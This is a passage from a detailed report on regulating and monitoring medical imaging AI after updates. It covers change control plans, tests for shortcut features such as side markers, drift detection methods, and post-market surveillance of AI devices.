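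The question about rerunning earlier patients' data is mainly meant to establish whether patients and doctors will learn of clinically meaningful differences. Rerunning the data would also produce the list of changed answers that a radiologist needs to look for a pattern. The manufacturer would need to do little more than label each case with its scanner, site and marker.

A manufacturer can answer every question in the December 2024 text without giving evidence of which features the model relies on. It would have to declare a new input, such as the patient's age, but the marker is already part of the image, so an image model can start using it without any change to its list of inputs.

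In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can predict that a patient will become unstable, whereas the old version could only detect instability as it began. To advertise that ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the claim would change the device's indications for use. When a model learns to rely on a marker, the manufacturer makes no new claim, so nothing prompts a submission even though the model has changed.

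FDA could close the gap without rewriting the guidance, where it describes its questions as examples and reserves the right to ask for more information about some types of device. A reviewer could ask for a shortcut test when a manufacturer first submits its plan. That is also the best time to ask, since the manufacturer can release later updates without another review.

### The draft guidance on the whole life of a device

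In January 2025, FDA published a broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives and on what to include in an application. It does not appear to be final. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the second tier of priorities for planned guidance. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

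Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, have asked FDA to revise the draft. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that they object to applying an approach designed for complex AI devices to all devices, and want the draft to match FDA's other guidance on AI. Their objection is partly valid for shortcut tests, because a model that reads chest X-rays from 50 hospitals has far more ways to recognise where its data came from than software that calculates a risk score from five laboratory values.

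### Plans outside the United States

FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, agreed five guiding principles for change control plans in 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted the same five headings in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90), published on 6 August 2026, according to RAPS.

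N90 covers all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI. It has the same three parts as FDA's guidance under slightly different names, but its Change Plan covers only performance evaluation and updates. It has no separate section on retraining, so a regulator that followed N90 alone might not ask which layers a manufacturer will train or what will trigger retraining.

IMDRF wants acceptance criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. As in the United States, a manufacturer should not release a change that fails them. N90 calls for comparing each change with the unchanged device and assessing all the changes together. It does not include FDA's recommendation to test against the last modified version, but it does call for manufacturers to monitor cumulative changes and confirm that the evidence still supports the device's intended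 use.

N90 does not address shortcuts or the features a model uses. A regulator could still interpret the requirement for clinically meaningful criteria as including a test for shortcuts, because a test that Model B passes provides little evidence of whether it can recognise disease.

N90 doesn't create legal requirements, and some countries do not accept these plans at all. Some countries that accept them may not allow changes for a single hospital or patient. A manufacturer could therefore be allowed to fine-tune a device for a hospital in one country but have to submit the same change for review in another. Countries also differ on which changes need authorisation, which affects what belongs in a plan.

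Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as one if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to plan their updates, but it does not specify a test for whether the model relies on shortcuts.

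Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues noted that an update can trigger a whole new assessment under this regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revisions, one of which would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a change control plan. Such plans could make manufacturers more willing to correct a known shortcut. As in the United States, the important decision would then be made when the plan is reviewed, in this case by the notified body.

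Change control plans would not cover the hospital-made devices that Freyer and colleagues worry about, because no notified body assesses those devices. The reform would let hospitals keep using them alongside a commercial equivalent for ten years, and during that time the hospital might be the only organisation checking what its retrained model relies on.

### Hospitals that retrain a device themselves

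A change control plan covers changes made by the manufacturer. N90 allows for local adaptation but describes it as led by the manufacturer, and suggests that the plan explain how the manufacturer and the hospital will work together. A hospital whose own staff fine-tune a purchased model is acting outside the plan.

A hospital that fine-tunes a deployed model can become responsible for the device. US regulations define a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and remanufacturers take on duties as manufacturers. Fine-tuning that raises a model's sensitivity could meet this definition. In the EU, anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.

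It is less clear how strictly regulators would apply these rules to a hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own patients. The exemption for devices that EU hospitals make and use themselves does not obviously cover a commercial product whose weights the hospital has changed. Such a hospital needs legal advice before it starts training. Choosing a decision threshold from a range that the manufacturer has already validated is much safer, because it does not change the weights.

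Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argued in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

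There are good reasons to regulate hospitals more lightly than manufacturers without exempting them. A teaching hospital that adapts a sepsis model to its own intensive-care unit can't easily do the work of a device company, and full regulation might lead it to keep using a model that no longer suits its patients. But a hospital also has less data than a manufacturer, from fewer places, so its model is more likely to learn shortcuts and conflict cases are harder to find. Any lighter rules should at least require the hospital to keep the original weights and run both versions on the same reference panel, because otherwise nobody could later establish what the fine-tuning had changed.

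Most hospitals would do better to ask the manufacturer to retrain the model as a local change under an authorised plan. The hospital could supply the images and the list of suspected shortcuts, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for the device.

### Generative AI and updates by suppliers

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer can describe a change in advance and measure its effect. Generative AI makes both harder. A device that drafts radiology reports can fail in many more ways than one that gives the probability of pneumonia, and it may run on a foundation model that another company updates.

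On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as competency-based. At a conference in October, US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to these products (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*). A US senator has released draft legislation that would give FDA new powers over AI (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The rules could therefore change considerably.

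Under the existing guidance, a device maker can release only the changes that its plan describes, but it may know nothing about its supplier's next model. It could keep using the old version while it tests the new one, if the supplier keeps the old version available. If the supplier replaced the model without notice, the device could change before its maker had tested it. A shortcut test is therefore useful only if a contract fixes the model version and guarantees notice of updates.

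Rerunning a benchmark after each supplier update would reveal many failures, and clinicians could review a sample of the device's reports. Neither check is designed to detect shortcuts. If the benchmark had the same mix of markers as the device's development data, Model B would score as well as Model A. Clinicians reviewing 100 reports would see about ten conflict cases, and Model B would get all of them wrong. But Model A would also make about ten mistakes in 100 reports, so the reviewers would notice a problem only if they recorded which images had the marker.

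This weakness matters when deciding whether to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That exchange could be reasonable for rare errors that no practical test would find in advance, but it is a poor one for a known shortcut. Model B misses every diseased patient who has no marker, yet its overall accuracy stays at 90% until staff change how they use the marker, so monitoring accuracy might not reveal the fault for years. A manufacturer could find it before release by testing the model on 20 diseased patients without the marker.

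### A sample clause for a shortcut test

The following illustrative clause shows how a manufacturer could add a shortcut test to a plan for a chest X-ray model. The wording does not come from a regulator or an authorised plan, and the limits would need clinical justification for a real device.

A plan might test for reliance on side markers as follows. Before retraining, the manufacturer will count the diseased and healthy images with and without a side marker from each site that supplies training data. Before release, it will run the original version, the version in use and the retrained version on the same test images, which nobody developing the model can access. These will include at least 314 diseased images without a marker and 314 healthy images with one. The retrained version's sensitivity on the unmarked diseased images, and its specificity on the marked healthy images, must be less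 than 5 percentage points below those of each earlier version, with the whole 95% confidence interval for each difference within this limit. The manufacturer will also add a marker to 400 healthy images that lack one, and a blank patch of the same size to copies of the same images. For each edit, the share of answers that change must be less than 3 percentage points higher in the retrained version than in the original, with the whole 95% confidence interval below this limit. If the retrained version fails any of these tests, the manufacturer will record the failure and will not release it. For a version trained for one hospital, the manufacturer will repeat the tests with that hospital's images and its own marker. If the hospital has too few images for the three-version comparison, the manufacturer will test those available, run the edited-image test and limit the release to shadow mode until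 it has enough.

The figure of 314 assumes that exactly one of the two versions is right in 10% of cases, as in the earlier sample-size calculation. Model C would fail the third step by a wide margin. In the edited-image test, it would change its answer on about 200 of the 400 healthy images, while Model A would change none.

The first step belongs in the plan's data management section, and the next three in performance evaluation. The Impact Assessment would list the marker as a risk and refer to these tests. A manufacturer with an authorised plan would generally need a new submission to add the clause, since FDA expects most changes to a plan to require review. The manufacturer could run the tests voluntarily in the meantime.

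If the clause names only the marker and a hospital discovers a year later that the model relies on chest drains, the plan has no test for them. The manufacturer could instead write a procedure for adding features to the list, with the same limits for each. FDA might accept that as specific enough, particularly because each addition would make the criteria stricter, but the guidance does not address this.

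### Whether regulators should require such a test

The main argument for a requirement is that FDA does not review individual updates made under a plan, so no reviewer can ask for another analysis before release if a result looks unusual. The manufacturer only has to meet the criteria it wrote earlier, which may be several years old. If those criteria measure only overall performance, a model can come to rely on a shortcut and still comply.

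The strongest objection to the clause is its cost. It requires 314 images in each of two rare groups to test a single feature, and the starting list of candidate shortcuts has 14 entries. Many manufacturers could not afford to test them all to this standard, and a small company might respond by updating its device less often. Patients would then have a model that had adapted poorly to new scanners or still relied on an old shortcut. More tests would also block more good updates by chance.

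A requirement could also give false reassurance. Manufacturers would train their models to pass the listed tests, and a model whose output no longer changed when a marker was pasted into the image might still identify the ward from the image's brightness. Regulators would have to make clear that passing means only that the model's reliance on the tested features did not increase by the amount tested for.

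Opponents of mandatory explanations, such as Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, would have less reason to object to this kind of test, because it is a more specific form of the validation they favoured. It measures the model's answers on chosen groups of patients and on edited images.

Regulators could reasonably require manufacturers to count diseased and healthy patients by site, scanner and other recorded features whenever they retrain a model. The count takes little work when the information is already in the image headers, and it would expose many of the conditions that produce shortcuts. Regulators could then require the full test only for features that are much more common in one group than the other, or that have caused problems in similar devices. The count would miss unrecorded features, such as surgical ink, so manufacturers would still need someone to look at a sample of the images.

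## Monitoring the updated model in hospital use

Tests before release cover only the scanners, patients and working habits of the time, and any of these can change once an update is in use. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They recommend separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model has become less accurate. Neither test is designed to show whether the model itself behaves differently after an update, which a hospital also needs to know.

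### What each signal can reveal

A hospital can monitor the scans that go into a model, the answers that come out, and how those answers compare with clinicians' judgements and later diagnoses. The table shows what would happen to each signal if the hospital replaced Model A, which relies on the lung, with Model B, which relies on the marker, and nothing else changed. It assumes that the clinicians are right and that the mix of patients and markers is the same as in the original 1,000 images.

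| Signal | What a change can reveal | Effect of replacing Model A with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image-file header fields | New scanner, department or age mix | None |
| Embeddings from a separate, fixed network | Changes in the images that the header does not record | None |
| Share of patients flagged as diseased | Different disease rate, images or model | Stays at 50% |
| Disagreement with clinicians | More mistakes by the model or the clinicians | Stays at 10% |
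| Accuracy once diagnoses arrive | Performance drift | Stays at 90% |
| Reference panel, rerun on the new version | Changed weights, image processing or threshold | 180 of 1,000 answers change |
| Old and new versions run side by side | Differences between versions on current patients | About 180 of every 1,000 answers differ |

A dashboard of inputs, output rates and accuracy would therefore look normal. Monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile, because a shortcut does the most harm when scanners or habits change. But input monitoring only detects changes in the patients or scanners, so it would miss a change in the model itself.

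A monitor that takes embeddings (a network's representations of images) from the deployed model will raise an alarm at almost any update that changes the model's internal layers, even if the patients are the same. The hospital can avoid this by taking the embeddings from a separate network that never changes. The hospital should also run its reference scans through the new version of the model to set a new baseline for output rates.

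### Comparing recent scans with earlier ones

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common way to compare two sets of embeddings. The squared value is

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x*′ are two different scans from the reference period, and *y* and *y*′ are two different recent ones. The similarity between any two scans is

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / σ)

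which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The constant σ controls how quickly it falls.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the reference scans, 0.62 among the recent scans and 0.55 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, the software pools the scans, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats the random split until it has 999 values. If 4 of them are 0.12 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

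A small p-value does not show what has changed, and different changes need different responses. If the disease has become more common (prevalence shift), the hospital may only need to recalibrate the model's probabilities. If a new scanner has altered the images (acquisition shift), the hospital may need to correct the images or fine-tune the model. Recalibrating for prevalence when a new scanner caused the change can make the probabilities worse.

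*Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish these cases without new diagnoses. One test compares the model's outputs between the reference scans and the new ones, and another compares embeddings from a separate network. The method uses a stricter significance level because it runs several tests. If either test finds a difference, the software estimates the new disease prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference scans to match it. If the embeddings no longer differ, the software attributes the change to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too.

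The researchers tested two ways of detecting shifts in the data, comparing outputs and comparing embeddings, on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They changed the mix of diagnoses, scanners or sexes and drew 200 samples for each scenario. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while comparing embeddings from any trained network detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs worked better for changes in disease rate.

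A 2025 conference version, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, reports that with 500 images (250 exams for mammography), the method named the right cause for 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of shifts in scanner or sex, and 75% of mixed shifts. The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient group, so the hospital still needs the header fields, although these alone would miss changes that no one records.

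The method also has no category for a change in how a feature relates to the disease. If staff in the original example began marking half of the images in each group, Model B would perform no better than chance. But half of all images would still have the marker and Model B would still flag half of the patients, so neither count would change. If only 5% of patients had the disease, the same change in marking would raise the share of marked images from 14% to 50%, and counting them would quickly reveal it.

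### Drift experiments on chest X-rays

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) took a model trained on Stanford X-rays and retrained its final layers on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They then compared each 30-day window of later Spanish images with a reference year, using a single score that combined header fields, image embeddings and the model's outputs. The score gave more weight to measures that had tracked accuracy in earlier data.

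Adding side-view images, which the model had not learned to read, lowered its AUC from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the score to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another test, with three children's X-rays added for every adult one, the score fell sharply but accuracy fell much less. An alarm would still have been useful there, since regulators rarely clear such models for children.

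Those changes were artificial and large. A later paper, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024), used all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The researchers used the stable period to set an alarm threshold of 10, with higher scores meaning more drift. The score rose rapidly in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic reached Massachusetts. With drift counted from the emergency declaration on 10 March, the monitor missed 27 of 479 windows and raised no false alarms. It missed those 27 because each window covered 30 days, so the first ones after the declaration still contained mostly older scans.

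The alarm was a poor guide to how much the model's performance had suffered. Detection of an enlarged heart became much worse, and the share of windows with an AUC in the normal range fell from 71% when the score was below the threshold to 5% when it was above. For fluid around the lungs, the share fell only from 100% to 89%, and detection of lung opacities improved. Merkow and colleagues call the score sensitive but not specific. The score also stayed high until the data ended more than a year later, so a second change during that time could have gone unnoticed. A hospital would have to choose a new reference period once it had checked the model on the new data.

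In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A monitor that combined embeddings and model outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed. Averages can hide changes in individual findings. When they altered the share of patients from each hospital, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

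The monitor was much more sensitive with larger samples. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a 40% enrichment with male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases tested. A large provider might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months. Sensitivity also varied by patient group. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the monitor, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers kept only images from the ten most-used devices, so the study provides little evidence about how quickly a monitor would detect a rare or new scanner.

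*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed most clearly that an alarm does not prove harm. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran them through two existing models. A monitor of the models' representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. The researchers then changed the representations directly six times, in directions that the output layer ignores. The representation monitor raised an alarm every time, although the models' answers had not changed.

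No single signal best predicted every kind of harm. The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted how much those probabilities would worsen, but a representation measure best predicted the loss of AUC. Both models were weak on these images, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 the researchers had originally required. Two stronger models later showed the same gap between representation alarms and harm.

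All four studies kept the model fixed while the images changed, so they provide evidence about detecting data drift but do not show that these monitors would detect a new shortcut after fine-tuning.

### False alarms and the cost of avoiding them

A hospital that tests ten independent signals daily at the 5% level runs 3,650 tests a year and should expect about 182 false alarms (3,650 × 0.05) even if nothing changes. At least one signal would raise an alarm on about 40% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and staff would soon stop investigating them.

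A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For example, a model might normally flag 10% of the 100 scans it reads each day, then start flagging 15%. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate the average time to the first alarm from monitoring the flagging rate.

| Testing rule for the ten signals | Level for each test | False alarms a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
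| Daily, no correction | 5% | 182 | 2.5 days |
| Daily, corrected for ten signals | 0.5% | 18 | 6 days |
| Daily, corrected for all 3,650 tests | 0.0014% | 0.05 | 82 days |
| Weekly, corrected for all 520 tests | 0.0096% | 0.05 | 11 days |

Correcting for a year of daily tests would leave the fault undetected for almost three months. Pooling a week of scans before each test gives the same protection against false alarms and detects the change in about 11 days, because an estimate from 700 scans is much more precise than one from 100. Additional daily tests with a strict limit could catch very large changes sooner.

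Real signals are rarely independent. A new scanner may change brightness, resolution and the header at once, so alarms tend to occur together, on fewer days than if they were independent. A 30-day rolling window updated daily also shares 29 days of scans with the previous window, so one unusual batch can cause alarms for weeks. The hospital should count these alarms as one event.

### Adding up evidence over time

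A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids treating each day or week as a fresh start. It keeps a running total that rises with evidence of a problem and falls, but never below zero, with evidence that all is well:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *w*(*t*)), with an alarm when *S*(*t*) > *h*

Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the model in 10% of audited cases, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each disagreement adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, to a running total, and each agreement adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. If the rate rises to 20%, the total grows by an average of 0.044 per case and takes roughly 90 cases to reach an alarm limit of 4. At 20 audits a week, that is about four and a half weeks. A limit of 6 would make false alarms roughly one-eighth as frequent but would take about 135 cases to reach.

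*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar chart for AI "judges", which grade the output of other clinical AI. It recommends a version that adjusts for each patient's risk, so that a run of difficult cases does not trigger an alarm. It also warns that rising disagreement in random audits may come from a change in the patients or in the clinical system being graded. Clinicians who audit a diagnostic model should read each scan before they see the model's answer, or they may just agree with it.

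This chart would not detect a switch from Model A to Model B, because disagreement would stay at 10%. A second chart limited to conflict cases would detect it after about three weeks. About two of the 20 cases audited each week would be conflict cases, and Model B would get all of them wrong. Six disagreements in a row would raise the total to 4.2, which is enough to trigger the alarm. To use this second chart, the hospital would have to record the marker in every audited case.

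### Late, missing and altered diagnoses

Accuracy is the most direct measure of a model's performance, but calculating it requires diagnoses that may arrive weeks later. If a biopsy result takes 30 days, today's accuracy figure describes last month's patients. Radiology reports arrive sooner, but the radiologist may have seen the model's answer before writing the report, which makes the report more likely to match it.

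Many patients never get a definitive diagnosis. Suppose a hospital orders a CT scan only for patients the model flags. In the original example, each model flags 500 patients, and 450 of them (90%) prove to have the disease. The 50 diseased patients that each model misses get no scan, so the records show no missed cases.

Checking a random sample of unflagged patients corrects this. In a sample of 100, the hospital would expect to find about ten missed cases with either model. About nine of those ten would have the marker with Model A, and none would with Model B. The hospital can therefore detect the shortcut from the sample only if someone records which images have the marker.

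Kore and colleagues point out that an audit sample can also become unrepresentative. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once 90% men. The error rate in the audit is 11%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate rises to 19%, but an audit of 90 men and 10 women still gives 11%.

Clinicians' responses to a model can distort its measured accuracy too. Imagine a sepsis model that flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock with standard care. Doctors give all 100 antibiotics early, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases. The share of correct alerts then appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed and has helped 20 people. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same effect in a model that predicts readmission, where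 patients with high predicted risk get more follow-up.

A simple remedy is to monitor only patients who received standard care, and to track calibration instead of overall accuracy. The hospital checks whether outcomes have changed among untreated patients who had the same predicted risk at different times. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this test can be valid even though the mix of untreated patients changes. These patients are mostly low-risk because doctors are more likely to treat high-risk patients, and the mix shifts as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

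This works if either treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment stays the same throughout. An update could break the second condition if doctors trust the new version more or less than the old one. Too much trust also slows detection, because few high-risk patients remain untreated.

Researchers built a CUSUM chart to monitor updated models, with limits that adapt as the model and its use change. They applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the calculator, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated. The researchers advise using separate data for retraining and monitoring.

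### Rerunning the panel and keeping the old version

A reference panel directly tests whether a model has changed, because the cases stay the same. Most image models give the same answer every time they process the same image. If a hospital reruns the panel and the probabilities differ by more than rounding error, then the weights, the image processing or the computer running the model has changed. The hospital can establish this without diagnoses or a statistical test. It should rerun the panel at every version change, and once a week in case a supplier updates something without notice.

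Language models need more care because their answers can differ from one run to the next. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. A hospital should repeat the panel several times on one version of the model to learn how much its answers normally vary.

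The panel cannot show how the model handles scanners introduced after the cases were chosen, but running the old and updated versions on current patients' scans can. Before release, the hospital can run the updated version in shadow mode, with its answers hidden from clinicians. After release, it can run the old version this way instead. Because both versions process the same scans, a change in patients or scanners cannot by itself explain a difference between their answers.

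The hospital should record which version flagged the patient in each disagreement, as well as the total number of disagreements. If the new version clears many patients whom the old one flags, clinicians should review those scans first. Running the old version on a random tenth of scans would reduce the cost, though the manufacturer would have to allow it.

Side-by-side comparisons of the old and new versions are harder to interpret for models that use health records. If the new version raises an alert and a doctor orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and may change the old version's next prediction. The hospital can compare the two versions' predictions up to the first alert, before either has influenced treatment.

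### When a new scanner exposes an old shortcut

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* lists causes of data drift, including new types of imaging, new software versions and changes in how staff acquire images. Any of these could expose a shortcut a model learned months earlier.

Suppose a hospital updates Model A to Model C, which gives the marker as much weight as the lung. The disease is present in 5% of scans. A year later, the hospital replaces the scanners whose images carry the marker, so the marker disappears.

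| Model C | Before the new scanners | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 45% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92.5% |
| Scans flagged | 14% | 7% |

The model now misses more than half of the diseased patients, yet its overall accuracy has risen because most patients are healthy and it raises fewer false alarms. It would also disagree with clinicians less often. The first useful warning would be the drop in flagged scans, which hospitals can detect without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

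Staff would naturally blame the scanners because the header fields changed on the same day. An investigator should first rerun the reference panel. If the answers match those from the day of the update, the software has not changed since then. The investigator should then run Model A on the new scans and compare its sensitivity with Model C's.

| Old version on the new scans | Updated version on the new scans | Most likely explanation |
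|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity holds | Sensitivity falls | The update made the model depend on something the new scans lack |
| Sensitivity falls | Sensitivity falls | Both versions share a shortcut, or the new images are harder to read |
| Sensitivity holds | Sensitivity holds | The patients changed, not the model's ability to detect disease |

Model A would still detect 90% of the diseased patients. Distinguishing that from Model C's 45% would take 20 cases, which would turn up in about 400 scans. If both versions were already running side by side, their disagreements would be a further clue. Of every 1,000 patients, each version flagged about 45 whom the other cleared before the change. Afterwards, Model A would flag about 70 whom Model C cleared, and Model C would flag none whom Model A cleared.

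To confirm that the missing marker is the cause, the investigator can paste it onto the new scans of diseased patients. If it is the cause, Model C's sensitivity would rise from 45% to 95%. If sensitivity did not change, the investigator would next check brightness, resolution and image processing.

The hospital should not wait for a complete explanation before returning to Model A, or before switching the model off if neither version performs well on the new scans. If it switches the model off, it needs to check that radiologists can manage the extra work. Rules on post-market surveillance determine whether it must also report the fault.

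### Retraining in response to an alarm

Another response is to fine-tune the model on data from the new scanners. The largest study of this approach in this report, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), used health records rather than images. The records came from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. The researchers trained a model on admissions from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

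The monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs, so it worked without data on which patients had died. It detected differences between academic and community hospitals, as well as changes at one hospital in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, D-dimer and BNP. The changes in ordering lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

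The monitor detected no shift when the researchers pooled data from the whole period, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Retraining when the monitor raised an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow time for outcomes to become available, and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a significance level of 1%. Training for too long made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier. These results came from a simulation on past records that evaluated the updated models' predictions but not which features they relied on.

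That omission matters because the data used for retraining after an alarm tends to be unusual. If a hospital installs a new scanner in intensive care first, 60 days of recent scans will associate that scanner with severe disease, and a model fine-tuned on them could come to rely on the scanner's signature instead of the marker. As with any other update, retraining after an alarm therefore requires counting the diseased and healthy patients for each scanner and running the conflict-case tests. If the counts are badly unbalanced, returning to Model A until other departments also use the new scanner would be safer than retraining at once.

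## Post-market surveillance and who can carry out the checks

If a hospital traces missed diagnoses to a shortcut, the hospital and the manufacturer may each have to report them. Incident reports are one part of post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety and performance information once a device is in use. The American reporting system dates from when devices were hardware, such as stents and hip implants. It works best when a device visibly fails and someone is hurt, but a shortcut usually produces missed diagnoses and false alarms that look like any other model's mistakes.

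### What has to be reported

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They generally have 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting malfunctions is optional. According to the law article *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA's 2025 draft guidance would go further by recommending that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after release.

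In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. They must also file a trend report if less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires clinical follow-up after release, in proportion to the device's risks. But *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that the continued performance of radiology AI has mostly not been systematically assessed. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a study of a skin-lesion device, calls manufacturers' surveillance duties unspecific and recommends that they publish their real-world results.

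Incident reports describe one patient at a time, but a single wrong answer rarely shows that a model is faulty. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. The fault appears only across a group, for instance if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease.

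Replacing Model A with Model B would not increase the number of mistakes. At a hospital that performs 20,000 scans a year, 5% of which show the disease, each model misses about 100 patients a year, so incident reports would show no trend. These reports become more useful once conditions change. When new scanners removed the marker in the earlier example, Model C's missed cases would have risen from about two a week to more than ten. Even then, doctors would have to discover the missed cases and connect them with the software before anyone filed a report.

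### What the safety databases contain

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may simply report problems more diligently, so these aren't necessarily the most dangerous AI devices. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate failure rates from it.

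The reports would be little help in investigating a shortcut. The event location was blank or marked "No information" in all 943, and the date was missing from 32%. Some also gave the wrong cause. In one, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart-scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 FDA-authorised AI devices and found nothing on 826 of them. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, which was more than half of the 43 recalls in the study. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may also have missed some reports.

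Other counts of recalls are similar. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of devices had been recalled and 5.2% had adverse-event reports. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Since few makers had retrained their devices by then, those early recalls probably involved the models as first released.

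Published surveillance plans are also scarce. The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which looked for gaps in the reporting on FDA-approved AI devices. Some manufacturers may have unpublished plans, so 9% is better read as the share of devices with a published plan.

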